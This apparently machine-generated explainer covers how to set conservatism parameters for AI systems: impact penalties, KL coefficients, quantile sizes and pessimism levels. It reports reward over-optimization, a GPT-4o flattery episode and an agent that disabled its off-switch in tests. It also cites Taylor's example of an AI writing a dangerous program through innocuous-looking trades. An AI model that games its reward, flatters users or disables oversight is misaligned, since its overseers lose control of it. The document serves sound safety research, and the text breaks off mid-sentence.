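# How strong should an AI system's caution be? Setting impact penalties, KL regularization, quantilization and pessimism

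## What conservatism settings are and why they must be chosen

A conservatism setting is a number that fixes how cautiously an AI system pursues the objective its designers have given it. Caution is needed because the objective nearly always only approximates what the designers want, and a system that pursues it hard enough tends to find cases where the two differ. Several methods hold the system back. An impact penalty lowers its score for changing the world, and KL regularization lowers it for departing from a familiar way of behaving. Quantilization makes the system choose at random among the better actions that a trusted source might take. Pessimism makes it value uncertain prospects below its best estimate of them. Designers must choose a number for each method because the mathematics doesn't determine it, and the options range from a setting where the method has no effect to one where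 the system achieves nothing its designers couldn't have had without it.

### A summarizer that optimized too hard

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI trained language models to summarize Reddit posts. They collected about 64,000 human judgments of which of two summaries was better and trained a second network, called a reward model, to predict those judgments. They then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model by trial and error to raise a score, to make the summarizer write text that the reward model scored highly. This worked well in moderation. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to copy human examples.

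The team also tested when the method breaks down by optimizing summarizers to different degrees against an earlier version of the reward model and asking people to judge the results. Quality rose at first and then fell, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. For a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics, a heavily optimized summarizer wrote "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons", before going on with triple question marks and swearing. The summaries still conveyed the rough gist of each post, but they used almost the same wording for posts about a broken fridge and a roommate's rent, and most of the samples ended in a plea for help.

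Widely used products have had milder versions of this problem. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, made it flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces this partly to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which helped weaken the primary signal that had kept flattery in check. The company's standard tests had looked good. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) attributes its models' frequent mentions of goblins to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. The reward favored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets the company audited, and the habit spread to answers outside that personality. OpenAI dealt with the flattery by reverting to the earlier model, and with the goblins by removing the reward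 and filtering the training data. Both fixes came only after someone noticed the problem, whereas a conservatism setting is meant to guard against problems nobody has noticed yet.

### Objectives, policies and distances between them

The *proxy objective* is the score that a system optimizes, and the *true objective* is what its designers want. For the summarizer, the proxy was the reward model's score and the true objective was a summary that people find good. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) writes the true objective as U* = U + I, where U is the explicit reward that the system receives and I is an implicit part that the designers care about but did not write down. Optimizing too hard does damage when it leads to actions with high U and very negative I.

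A *policy* is a rule that assigns a probability to every available action, given everything the system has done and observed. A language model is a policy whose actions are the pieces of text it can produce. The *expected utility* of an action is the average of the utilities it might lead to, each weighted by its probability. For example, a gamble that yields a utility of 10 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise has an expected utility of 3. An expected utility maximizer always takes the action with the highest expected utility. Jessica Taylor, who introduced quantilization, described a maximizer whose task is to win money on the stock market, without regard for whether it causes a crash. *New paper*, an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), repeats this example.

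Every method of restraint needs a point of comparison. For most, this is a *base policy*, a trusted or familiar way of acting that the method keeps the system close to. The base policy might be a record of what human demonstrators do, or the language model as it stood before reinforcement learning. An impact penalty instead measures change against a *baseline action*, usually doing nothing. Doing nothing can be harmful, though. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of the field, repeats the example of a self-driving car entering a curve, which crashes if it does nothing.

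The usual measure of distance from a base policy is the *KL divergence*, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a policy π and a base policy π₀ it is

KL(π‖π₀) = Σₐ π(a) · ln[π(a)/π₀(a)],

where the sum runs over all actions a. The fraction inside the logarithm is the *density ratio*: how many times more likely the action is under the new policy than under the old one. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

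Suppose a chatbot's base policy gives a flattering reply 10% of the time and a frank one 90% of the time, and training shifts the split to 50–50. The density ratio is now 5 for flattery and about 0.56 for frankness. The KL divergence is 0.5 × ln 5 + 0.5 × ln 0.56, or roughly 0.80 − 0.29 = 0.51 nats. If the chatbot always flattered, the divergence would be ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. If the base policy never flattered, even one flattering reply in a million would make the divergence infinite. The order of the two policies also matters, and swapping them here gives 0.37 nats. For comparison, the summarizer that wrote about the "28yo dude" had reached a KL divergence of 250 from its base policy.

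### The four methods

**Impact penalties.** The system maximizes

u − λR,

where u is the proxy objective, R measures how much the system changes the world relative to the baseline, and λ is the impact weight. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, use this form, with the letter μ for the weight. They put an upper limit on u and none on R, so that no gain in u can pay for an unlimited impact. Their baseline is the world in which nobody ever managed to turn the AI on. One of their proposals for R describes the world by a huge number of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. R is then the largest difference that turning on the AI makes to the probability of any combination of those facts.

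**KL regularization.** The system maximizes

E[r] − β · KL(π‖π₀),

where E[r] is the expected proxy reward and β is the KL coefficient. Stiennon and colleagues used this formula, with the summarizer as it stood before reinforcement learning as the base policy. They give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the model from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps the summaries similar to those on which the reward model learned to judge. Designers can also turn the arrangement around and choose a KL budget, a target or ceiling for the divergence itself. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes both options: a constant β, or one that varies during training to reach a particular divergence.

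**Quantilization.** The system ranks the base policy's actions by the proxy objective and samples from the top share q:

π(a) = π₀(a)/q if a is in the top q, and 0 otherwise.

The share q is measured in probability, so a 0.1-quantilizer draws from the top-ranked actions that together have a probability of 0.1 under the base policy. (An action that straddles the cutoff gets whatever probability is left over.) No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base policy, so if harm cannot be negative, the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base policy.

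**Pessimism.** The system maximizes a lower bound on value,

V̂(π) − κ · σ(π),

where V̂ is the best estimate of how well a policy will do, σ is the uncertainty of that estimate and κ sets the pessimism level. Statistical versions choose κ so that the true value lies above the bound with probability 1 − δ, the confidence level. Other versions replace the subtraction with a worst case over an *ambiguity set*, a collection of models of the world that the system treats as possible. In Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, an idealized agent ranks its models of the world by probability and takes them from the top until they cover a chosen share of its belief. It then follows the policy whose expected reward is best in the worst of those models. An agent whose set covers 95% of its belief is "95% pessimistic". When a human or otherwise trusted mentor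 seems likely to do much better, or when every option might yield nothing, the agent lets the mentor choose.

### The two ends of each scale

| Method | Unrestrained end | Cautious end |
|---|---|---|
| Impact penalty | λ = 0: maximizes the proxy | very large λ: does nothing |
| KL regularization | β near 0: maximizes the proxy | very large β: reproduces the base policy |
| Quantilization | q near 0: takes the best-scoring action that the base policy ever takes | q = 1: reproduces the base policy |
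| Pessimism | κ = 0: maximizes the best estimate | very large κ: avoids whatever is uncertain, or defers to a mentor |

The entry for quantilization is less extreme than the others in its column, because a quantilizer never takes an action that has zero probability under the base policy. Pessimism differs at the cautious end. Cohen and Hutter proved that an agent that grows ever more pessimistic need not become indistinguishable from its mentor. In their counterexample, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives ½. At any level of pessimism, the agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time, because it has learned that heads gives more reward and has no reason to expect it to go badly.

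The symbols and names for these settings can mislead. In *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), η multiplies the KL penalty, so a value near zero produces a policy that mostly maximizes reward. In *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026), η has the opposite effect, and a very small value returns the base policy. That paper adds that learning can then become trivial, because the base policy may already meet the target without any data. Carey calls q the "leniency", although a larger q makes a quantilizer more cautious.

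Experiments with language models confirm that a KL penalty can be too weak or too strong. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, found that people gave poor ratings to models trained with a KL coefficient of 0 or 2, and that the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02. Those values do not carry over to other projects. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compared two reward models and found that the best coefficient differed between them. With the 13-billion-parameter reward model, performance dropped sharply as the coefficient shrank, but with the 70-billion-parameter one, small coefficients improved performance.

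Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that methods that make an agent optimize less strongly restrict all of its planning and execution. It says this reduces performance significantly, and it does not expect the benefits to justify the loss. The InstructGPT result suggests that this is too negative about small amounts of restraint, since a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 produced better-rated models than no penalty. When the proxy is faulty, some caution improves performance on the true objective, and performance starts to fall only when caution increases beyond that point.

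A good value in between may also be hard to find, or may not exist. Armstrong and Levinstein consider the obvious procedure for setting an impact penalty: start with a weight so large that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. Nobody knows how fast to lower it. An operator might lower it a million times with no effect, and the next step might skip the safe range and land in the dangerous one. There might even be no safe range, because news that the AI had done something could affect economic policy or the future development of AI. In that case, the AI would either do nothing or have a large impact, whatever the weight.

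### When a calibration is principled

A *calibration* is a rule that derives a conservatism setting from data or from a stated tolerance for harm. It is principled if the setting follows from both a tolerance stated in advance and quantities that can be measured before the system runs at that setting. For example, the tolerance might be "dangerous advice in no more than one reply in a thousand", and the measurable quantity might be how often the base policy gives such advice now.

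The InstructGPT coefficient does not pass. The researchers tried a range of values and kept the ones that people liked best, which is a sensible way to build a product, but they did not base the choice on a tolerance for harm. They also had to run the bad settings to find out that they were bad, which is acceptable when the worst result is a poor answer in a test, but not when it is a market crash. Cohen and Hutter's pessimism level fails on the other count. Their theorem does connect it to a tolerance, the probability that the agent causes some kind of event that has never happened before. But the bound also depends on the probability that the agent initially assigned to the true model of the world, which nobody can measure without knowing which model is true.

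*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) comes much closer. The user sets a tolerable level of risk and supplies data from a policy already known to be safe. Conformal calibration, a statistical technique that uses past data to set a threshold that keeps an error rate below a chosen level, then determines how far an untested policy may depart from the safe one. The guarantee holds for a finite amount of data, and the user does not need to tune anything or identify the correct class of models. The method does require a safe policy to start from and a measure of loss that has a known upper limit and can be scored on the data. The guarantee does not cover harms that those scores fail to capture, however small the user's tolerance.

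## Setting the weight on an impact penalty

In Armstrong and Levinstein's formula, u − λR, the weight λ is the amount of the proxy objective u that the AI will give up to avoid one more unit of impact R. The two quantities rarely have the same units. If u counts paperclips and R is a difference between two probabilities, λ is a number of paperclips per unit of probability and has no obvious value. The right value also depends on how the designers describe the world. Armstrong and Levinstein want the description to include millions or billions of facts, and any particular combination of a billion facts is extremely improbable. R is therefore tiny unless the AI makes some combination likely, and designers who added more facts would usually have to raise λ to keep the AI equally cautious.

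### Attainable utility preservation

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced a more practical measure of impact, attainable utility preservation (AUP). It measures an action's impact by how much the action changes what the agent could achieve afterward. A factory robot that spills paint interferes with every goal that involves a clean floor, and one that breaks a machine can no longer make anything that requires the machine. The designers can't write down the true objective, but an action that makes many goals harder to achieve probably makes that one harder too.

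The designers give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, which in the original experiments were random numbers attached to the states of a small game. For each function, the agent learns a value Qᵢ(s, a). This is the total future reward, with later rewards counting slightly less, that it could collect by taking action a in state s and then pursuing that function alone. The penalty adds up how far an action moves these values from where doing nothing (∅) would leave them:

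Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

The agent then maximizes

r(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s),

where r is the proxy reward and Scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅) is the total value that remains attainable if the agent does nothing. Suppose there are two auxiliary functions with values of 10 and 30 after doing nothing, and pushing a crate lowers them to 9 and 25. The penalty is 1 + 5 = 6, the scale is 40 and the ratio is 0.15. With λ = 0.67, pushing the crate costs the agent 0.1 points of reward.

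The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses, even though nobody minds an agent becoming better at the right goal. Counting gains discourages the agent from disabling its off-switch. If doing nothing would lead to shutdown, disabling the switch greatly increases what the agent can attain, and a penalty on losses alone would not count that increase. When Turner and colleagues penalized only losses, their agent did disable the switch. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the same comparison with doing nothing but penalizes only negative effects, which probably removes this protection.

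The choice of baseline also changes how heavily a given λ penalizes the agent. AUP compares each action with doing nothing at that step. An alternative is to compare with a world in which the agent never acted. Under that baseline, an agent that rescues a vase from a conveyor belt is penalized at every later step as long as the vase stays whole. It may therefore collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

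### Two jobs for one number

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that λ generally has to convert units of impact into units of reward. It also expresses how cautious the designers want the agent to be. Someone who finds that a λ of 0.67 works well cannot tell how much of that value is unit conversion and how much is caution.

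AUP's scale term does part of the conversion. If the designers multiply every auxiliary reward by 1,000, the penalty and the scale both grow a thousandfold and the crate's ratio stays at 0.15. λ is therefore the amount of proxy reward that would just compensate the agent for losing everything it could attain on the auxiliary functions.

The proxy reward still has its own units, however. Turner and colleagues prove that designers who multiply it by 10 must also multiply λ by 10 to get the same behavior. The usual scale term also doesn't cancel a constant added to the auxiliary rewards. Adding 1 to each reward raises every value by 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the factor by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. Turner and colleagues used γ = 0.996, which would turn the values of 10 and 30 into 260 and 280. Pushing the crate would still change them by a total of 6, but the scale would rise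 from 40 to 540, so the ratio would drop from 0.15 to about 0.01. The paper also offers an alternative that avoids this problem, which is to divide by the penalty for some mild reference action.

### The switching weight

Write r(a) for an action's reward and p(a) for its penalty after any scaling. The baseline action has a penalty of zero, so another action beats it only if r(a) − λp(a) > r(∅), or

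λ < [r(a) − r(∅)] / p(a).

The right-hand side is the action's *switching weight*, the reward it gains over the baseline per unit of penalty. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) prove that the agent always takes the baseline action once λ reaches the largest switching weight. The proof assumes that there are finitely many states and actions and that every action except the baseline has some penalty.

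An action must also score higher than the alternatives. Suppose that doing nothing has a reward and penalty of 0, a modest action has a reward of 0.6 and a penalty of 1, and a reckless action has a reward of 1 and a penalty of 3. The modest action beats doing nothing when λ is below 0.6. It beats the reckless action when 0.6 − λ > 1 − 3λ, or when λ is above 0.2. The agent therefore takes the modest action only when λ is between 0.2 and 0.6.

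If the reckless action's reward rises to 2, the modest action beats it only when λ is above 0.7, and at those weights doing nothing beats them both. The agent therefore doesn't choose the modest action at any λ. As the designers lower λ, the agent does nothing until λ reaches two-thirds and then takes the reckless action.

| λ | Modest action's score | Reckless action's score (reward 1) | Choice | Reckless action's score (reward 2) | Choice |
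|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.2 | −1.4 | Nothing | −0.4 | Nothing |
| 0.65 | −0.05 | −0.95 | Nothing | 0.05 | Reckless |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.2 | Modest | 0.8 | Reckless |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | Reckless | 1.7 | Reckless |

A suitable weight exists only if the modest action earns more reward per unit of penalty than the reckless one. Here it earns 0.6, while the reckless action earns 0.33 in the original version and 0.67 in the altered one. (A cap on the penalty of, say, 1.5 would select the modest action in both versions, for reasons that belong with the comparison of weights and budgets below.)

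Armstrong and Levinstein's upper limit on u helps here, especially if, as they recommend, scores near the limit are fairly easy to reach. If u can't exceed 1, the reckless action can never earn 2. If a modest action scores 0.6 with a penalty of 1, then at some weight it will beat any rival whose penalty is above about 1.7. If it scores 0.9, that threshold falls to about 1.1.

### Weights chosen in experiments

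Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, small games played on a grid of squares. In one, the agent had to reach a goal without pushing a crate into a corner from which it could not retrieve it. They used λ = 0.67 as their default and counted outcomes at other values. With λ above 1, the agent never finished. Reaching the goal ended the game and left the agent unable to collect auxiliary reward, so the penalty equaled the whole scale and their ratio was 1. The goal was worth 1 point, which left a net reward of 1 − λ. The limit of 1 came from the size of the goal's reward and the rule that ended the game, and a goal worth 10 points would have moved it to 10. With small values of λ, the agent began pushing the crate into the corner again. The paper concludes that designers can seemingly lower λ until the agent is effective, which reduces the risk of deploying one that is not cautious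 enough.

In the off-switch test, the weight needed depended on how impact was measured. A version of AUP that looked one step ahead left the switch alone only when λ was above 1. For an auxiliary function that gives 1 point for every step the agent stays on, this version's penalty for disabling the switch was 1. The penalty would have been 1/(1 − γ), or 250, if disabling the switch had been compared with actual shutdown. A version that simulated nine steps ahead left the switch alone at the default weight.

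Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) tried a cruder penalty in *SafeLife 1.0*, a game in which cells live and die according to the rules of Conway's Game of Life. The agent earned three points for each live cell it created in a target area, or one point for each unwanted red cell it removed. It paid λ for every cell that differed from the start of the level, apart from its own cell and its goals. The researchers measured side effects by the disturbance to green cells, which had no bearing on the reward. In levels without random elements, the results were as follows, with each figure a fraction of the maximum possible:

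| λ | Creating cells: performance | Creating cells: side effects | Removing cells: performance | Removing cells: side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| 1.5 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| 2.0 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.10 |

Wainwright and Eckersley thought that a penalty weight of λ = 1.0 gave a good trade-off, although they called the safety performance "quite poor". In the creation task, this weight reduced side effects by 40% and performance by about an eighth. At 1.5, performance fell by more than a further third, and the average attempt nearly reached the limit of 1,000 steps.

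The penalty did much worse in other kinds of level. Some levels had generators that kept producing yellow cells at random, and the agent could reduce its penalty by destroying the new cells. In the removal task, setting λ to 0.5 lowered the disturbance to green cells from 0.28 to 0.23 but raised the disturbance to yellow cells from 0.09 to 0.91. In levels where the agent only had to find the exit, λ = 0.1 cut the share it completed from 64% to 6.7%, while side effects rose slightly. Doubling the weight made both results worse.

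Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) applied AUP to the same game in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. They dropped the scale term, used a single auxiliary function learned from random exploration, and raised λ gradually during training to a final value of 0.1, 0.5, 1 or 5. At 0.1, the agent earned 98% as much reward as one without a penalty and caused just over half as many side effects. At 0.5 it was more conservative, and at higher values it stopped moving. They tuned the settings on one easy task and then used them on others. Side effects were 39% of the unpenalized agent's in a creation task with random generators, but about 75% in a removal task.

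The preferred weights in these experiments were 0.67, 1.0 and 0.1. They don't indicate which team was most cautious, because each multiplies a different measure of impact.

All of that work is from 2019 and 2020, and experiments with a fixed impact weight have been scarce since. In one of the few, Overman and Bayati put an AUP agent in a gridworld where wildlife was plentiful in summer and sparse in winter. With λ fixed at 0.2, the agent's longest wait was 24 steps in summer and 33 in winter, when there was less wildlife to harm. They argue that AUP has no principled way to choose λ to meet a safety target, so they adjust λ during operation instead, as a later section describes.

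Recent work on training AI agents more often penalizes specific violations than impact in general, but too much emphasis on the penalty still leads to inaction. *RLVP* (2026) found that agents trained on a penalty for breaking rules, with no reward for completing the task, ended every run with zero success, which it calls the "inaction trap". Agents achieved high success with almost no violations when training combined the penalty with a reward for the outcome, credit for complying and demonstrations of compliant behavior.

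### Lowering the weight until the system is useful

A bad weight does no damage in a game. For a system that acts in the world, the usual method is to start with a very large weight λ and lower it until the system does something useful, though Armstrong and Levinstein distrust this approach.

Lowering λ by a single step can take the agent from doing nothing to acting dangerously, even when a safe range exists. In the original three-action example, designers who start at 1.15 and lower λ by 0.5 each time will see the agent do nothing at 0.65 and act recklessly at 0.15. Smaller steps would avoid this. Halving λ each time would also work, because the top of the safe range is three times the bottom. But the designers cannot know this in advance. The bottom of the range depends on the reward and penalty of the reckless action, and if they knew about that action they could forbid it. In the altered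 example, where the reckless action earns 2, no step size helps. Lindner and colleagues add that other common procedures for tuning such a number have the same weakness.

The recipe also assumes that the designers can tell when to stop. Naiff and Goel point out that an AI might foresee long-term effects that people do not, so its designers could leave the safe range without noticing. Lindner and colleagues suggest testing an agent in a series of environments that increasingly resemble the real one. That should catch some bad weights before they do harm. But in SafeLife, a weight tuned on one task gave much less protection on another task in the same game, which is a reason to doubt this approach.

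Some measures of impact have flaws that tuning the weight λ cannot fix. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant, with a reward for the rate of production and a penalty for the mass of waste released. If two reactions are equally productive, the AI will choose the one with less waste at every positive λ, even if that waste is toxic and the other reaction gives off only oxygen. The designers can avoid the toxic waste only by setting λ so high that the plant shuts down.

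Armstrong and Levinstein propose keeping λ high and exempting the effect that the designers want. For example, the designers might leave the content of the AI's messages out of R, so that the AI can give advice without being penalized for the consequences of that advice, while influence by any other route is still penalized in full. The designers then no longer need a weight low enough to permit useful work, but they do need some other way to check the messages, which could be dangerous themselves.

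### Reading the weight as a belief

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues say that λ can loosely represent the designers' beliefs about how badly they may have specified the reward. Lindner and colleagues give a similar Bayesian interpretation, in which the penalty encodes prior knowledge and λ controls how far the result may move from it. This suggests a reply to Armstrong and Levinstein. If λ expresses a belief, designers can determine its value before the system runs and don't need to lower it step by step.

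In a simple version, the true objective is r − c·p, where c is the unknown harm done by each unit of impact. If the designers think there is a 90% chance that impact is harmless and a 10% chance that each unit does 4 points of harm, the expected value of c is 0.4. An agent that maximizes the expected true objective should therefore use λ = 0.4. In the original example, this agent takes the modest action.

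When the reckless action's reward is 2, the same agent acts recklessly. Given its beliefs, this is the right choice, because the expected harm is 1.2 and the net gain is 0.8, compared with 0.2 for the modest action. Choosing the reckless action is therefore a defect only if harm grows faster than the penalty, which is the case designers worry about most. If a penalty of 1 means a broken vase and a penalty of 3 means an irreversible disaster, no single value of c describes the harm, and an average can make the disaster look acceptable.

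The reply also leaves open where the beliefs come from. Turner and colleagues do not derive 0.67 from any estimate of how wrong their reward might be. λ also can't measure belief by itself, because designers have to change it whenever they rescale the reward, and rescaling doesn't make the reward any more or less trustworthy. The Bayesian reading is useful for making designers state their assumptions about harm, but they then have to search for c instead of λ.

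A result from Overman and Bayati comes closer to a principled way to set the weight. Suppose the baseline action is harmless, no action's reward exceeds the baseline's by more than B, and every harmful action has a penalty of at least m. Then any λ of at least B/m rules out all harmful actions, as long as the agent resolves ties in favor of the baseline. In the original example, B is 1 and m is 3, so a weight of one-third is enough and still permits the modest action. When the reckless action's reward is 2, the required weight is two-thirds, and the agent does nothing. If the scores behind the penalty could be wrong by a total of e, the minimum weight rises to B/(m − 2e).

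Designers can often find B, because they write the reward and can cap it. The minimum penalty m is much harder to establish, because it has to hold for every harmful action, including those nobody has thought of. In the chemical plant, a leak of a few grams of a sufficiently toxic gas would bring m close to zero, and the weight needed to rule out that leak would keep the plant from running at all.

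## Setting the quantile size

Designers have to change an impact weight whenever they rescale the reward, but they can keep the same quantile size q, because q is a share of probability and a quantilizer uses the proxy objective only to rank actions. To choose q, they still need to know something about the harm the base policy would cause, but they can often observe that policy before the quantilizer runs.

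### The 1/q bound

A quantilizer gives each action in the top share q of the base policy π₀ a probability of π₀(a)/q, except that an action straddling the cutoff gets only the remaining probability. Suppose the base policy takes four actions, ranked from best to worst, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.3 and 0.5. With q = 0.1, the top action fills half of the top share and part of the next action fills the rest, so the quantilizer picks each of them half the time and never picks the other two. The top action is now 10 times as likely as under the base policy, and the next one is about 3.3 times as likely.

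Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. No action's probability exceeds π₀(a)/q, so

E[c] under the quantilizer = Σ π(a)c(a) ≤ Σ [π₀(a)/q] · c(a) = (1/q) · E[c] under the base policy.

This result, Taylor's bound, holds for every non-negative cost, including costs nobody has thought of. The worst case arises only if all the harm lies among the top-ranked actions. If harm is unrelated to the proxy score, the quantilizer causes no more of it on average than the base policy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to picking from a heap of apples with one rotten apple. If the heap holds 1,000 apples and the picker chooses at random from the 100 that look best, the chance of getting the rotten one is at most 1%.

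Designers can use the bound to set q by dividing the base policy's expected harm by the harm they will tolerate. If a chatbot's base policy gives dangerous advice in one reply in 20,000 and the designers will accept one in 1,000, they can use q = 0.05.

A quantilizer earns at least as much proxy reward as any other policy with the same guarantee. Suppose a policy makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as the base policy does. If that action is the only harmful one, expected harm is also more than 1/q times its level under the base policy, which breaks the guarantee. A policy that keeps the guarantee however harm is distributed across actions must therefore give each action a probability of at most π₀(a)/q. A quantilizer earns the most proxy reward possible under that limit by raising the best action to its maximum probability, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities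 add up to 1.

The limit on losses depends on choosing actions at random. Carey points out that an algorithm that weighs proxy reward against resemblance to human behavior can still have unlimited losses if it then picks a single action. If the range of actions is continuous, any single action has probability zero under the base policy, so its density ratio is infinite.

### Choosing q from the hidden cost

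Designers who have no fixed tolerance for harm can choose the q that guarantees the best true result. Carey's "robust reward problem" starts from the split between explicit reward U and hidden part I, and adds the assumption that the demonstrations that make up the base policy have an expected I of at least −k, so k limits the base policy's expected hidden loss. The reasoning is that a good teacher who leaves something out of the stated reward will still show it in the demonstrations.

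If I is never positive, then −I is a non-negative cost and Taylor's bound applies to it. The quantilizer's expected true reward is therefore at least

E[U] − k/q,

where E[U] is its expected proxy reward. Lowering q raises the first term, because the quantilizer becomes choosier, but it also increases the possible hidden cost.

Suppose that the base policy's proxy rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The top share q then has an average reward of 1 − q/2, and the guarantee is

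1 − q/2 − k/q.

Setting the derivative to zero gives q = √(2k). If k = 0.005, the best q is 0.1. The expected proxy reward is then 0.95 and the hidden cost is at most 0.05, so the guarantee is 0.90. Imitating the base policy (q = 1) guarantees only 0.5 − 0.005 = 0.495.

In this example, the worst action the quantilizer might take has a proxy reward of 0.90, the same as the guarantee. The two are equal whenever proxy rewards vary continuously and the best q lies between 0 and 1. Adding an action to the pool improves the guarantee as long as that action's proxy reward is above the current guarantee, so designers can keep lowering the cutoff until it equals the guarantee.

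The best q depends on the proxy rewards as well as on k. With k still at 0.005, if a fifth of the base policy's actions have a proxy reward of 0.9 and the rest have 0.4, the best q is 0.2, with a guarantee of 0.875. If only one action in 200 has a proxy reward of 0.9, imitation is best, because a quantilizer that took only those rare actions could raise the hidden cost 200-fold, from 0.005 to 1, which is more than its proxy reward. Quantilization is therefore most useful when good actions are already fairly common in the base policy.

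With this formula, underestimating k is much worse than overestimating it. The table shows what happens in the evenly spread example if designers use q = 0.1 because they believe k is 0.005, but the real value is 100 times smaller or larger.

| Real k | Guarantee with q = 0.1 | Best q | Guarantee with the best q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.005 | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | −4.05 | 1 | 0 |

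Overestimating k a hundredfold costs the designers 0.04 of guaranteed reward, while underestimating it by the same factor costs them 4.05. An underestimate is also easy to make. A k of 0.5 could come from a harm of 500,000 that happens once in a million actions, and a few thousand demonstrations would probably contain no sign of it. (How to estimate k in such cases is a question for a later section.)

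### When the guarantee fails

The derivation assumed that hidden effects are never good. Carey also covers the case where an action's hidden benefit can be as large as some limit b. The guarantee then becomes

E[U] − (k + b)/q + b.

The possible benefit makes the guarantee worse because it can offset harm in the average. If most of the base policy's actions do a little unseen good, a few can do considerable harm while the average stays near zero. In the evenly spread example with k = 0.005, a b of only 0.1 reduces the guarantee at q = 0.1 from 0.90 to zero. The best q rises to 0.46, with a guarantee of 0.64. For b of about 0.5 or more, the designers can do no better than imitation. Carey proves that if hidden effects have no limit in either direction, every policy except exact imitation can do arbitrarily badly.

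For example, suppose that 1% of a base policy's actions have a hidden harm of 1,000 and another 1% have a hidden benefit of 1,000, so that k is zero. If the harmful actions score well on the proxy and the beneficial ones don't, a 0.1-quantilizer takes the harmful actions 10% of the time and never takes the beneficial ones, so its expected hidden loss is 100. Ordinary human behavior may be like this, because small acts can have large and distant consequences that happen to cancel out on average. MIRI's announcement of Taylor's paper lists as one of the method's weaknesses that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

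Quantilization is also the wrong choice when hidden harm is limited but hidden benefit is not. Carey shows that the best guarantee then comes from either maximizing the proxy or imitating the base policy. For instance, if no action can cause more than 0.05 of hidden harm, a maximizer in the evenly spread example is guaranteed a true utility of at least 0.95.

A harmful base policy weakens the bound even when hidden effects are never good. If the base policy causes an accident 1% of the time, a 0.1-quantilizer may cause one up to 10% of the time, and with q = 0.01 the bound rises to 100% and rules out nothing. *Embedded Agency* asks where "trusted" distributions would come from. The usual answer is records of human behavior, but people occasionally do things that would be dangerous if an AI did them often. MIRI's announcement suggests that a quantilizer will avoid handing its work to a maximizer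 as long as this would be bizarre under the base policy. But software engineers routinely launch optimization programs. If a base policy modeled on them does so in one action in 1,000, a 0.01-quantilizer might do so in as many as one action in 10.

### Repeated decisions

A system that makes many decisions can quantilize each one separately or quantilize whole plans. Taylor compared the two with a pair of identical games. In each game, the player names a number between 0 and 1 and earns that amount. The base policy names numbers uniformly at random. Let q be one-eighth.

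A player who quantilizes each game separately always names numbers between 0.875 and 1. The base policy names such a pair 1/64 of the time, so if all the harm comes from these pairs, the player's expected harm is 64 times the base policy's. A player who quantilizes the pair as a whole picks from the best eighth of pairs, those that add up to at least 1.5, so the expected harm is at most 8 times the base policy's. This safer player earns less, averaging 1.67 across the two games compared with 1.875.

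The worst-case factor grows quickly with more decisions, reaching (1/q)ⁿ after n separate decisions. To keep the total factor at 10 over 100 decisions, designers would need to set q to about 0.977 for each decision, which would let the system rule out only the worst 2.3% of its options.

If harms add up from one decision to the next, quantilizing each decision separately is safe, because the total harm is at most 1/q times the base policy's. But Taylor describes a case where harms don't add up like this. An AI buys or sells one share every minute, and its base policy chooses each half the time. Another computer records the trades as ones and zeros, and after a million minutes it runs the file as a program. The AI could write a dangerous program through its trades without ever making a trade more than twice as likely as under the base policy.

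Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, works with a version of quantilization for a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between states and its next state depends only on its present state and action. In this version, harm comes from an unknown penalty attached to each state. Let d(s) be the share of its time that a policy spends in state s, with later times counting for less, and let d₀(s) be the same share for the base policy. A "quantilal" policy maximizes

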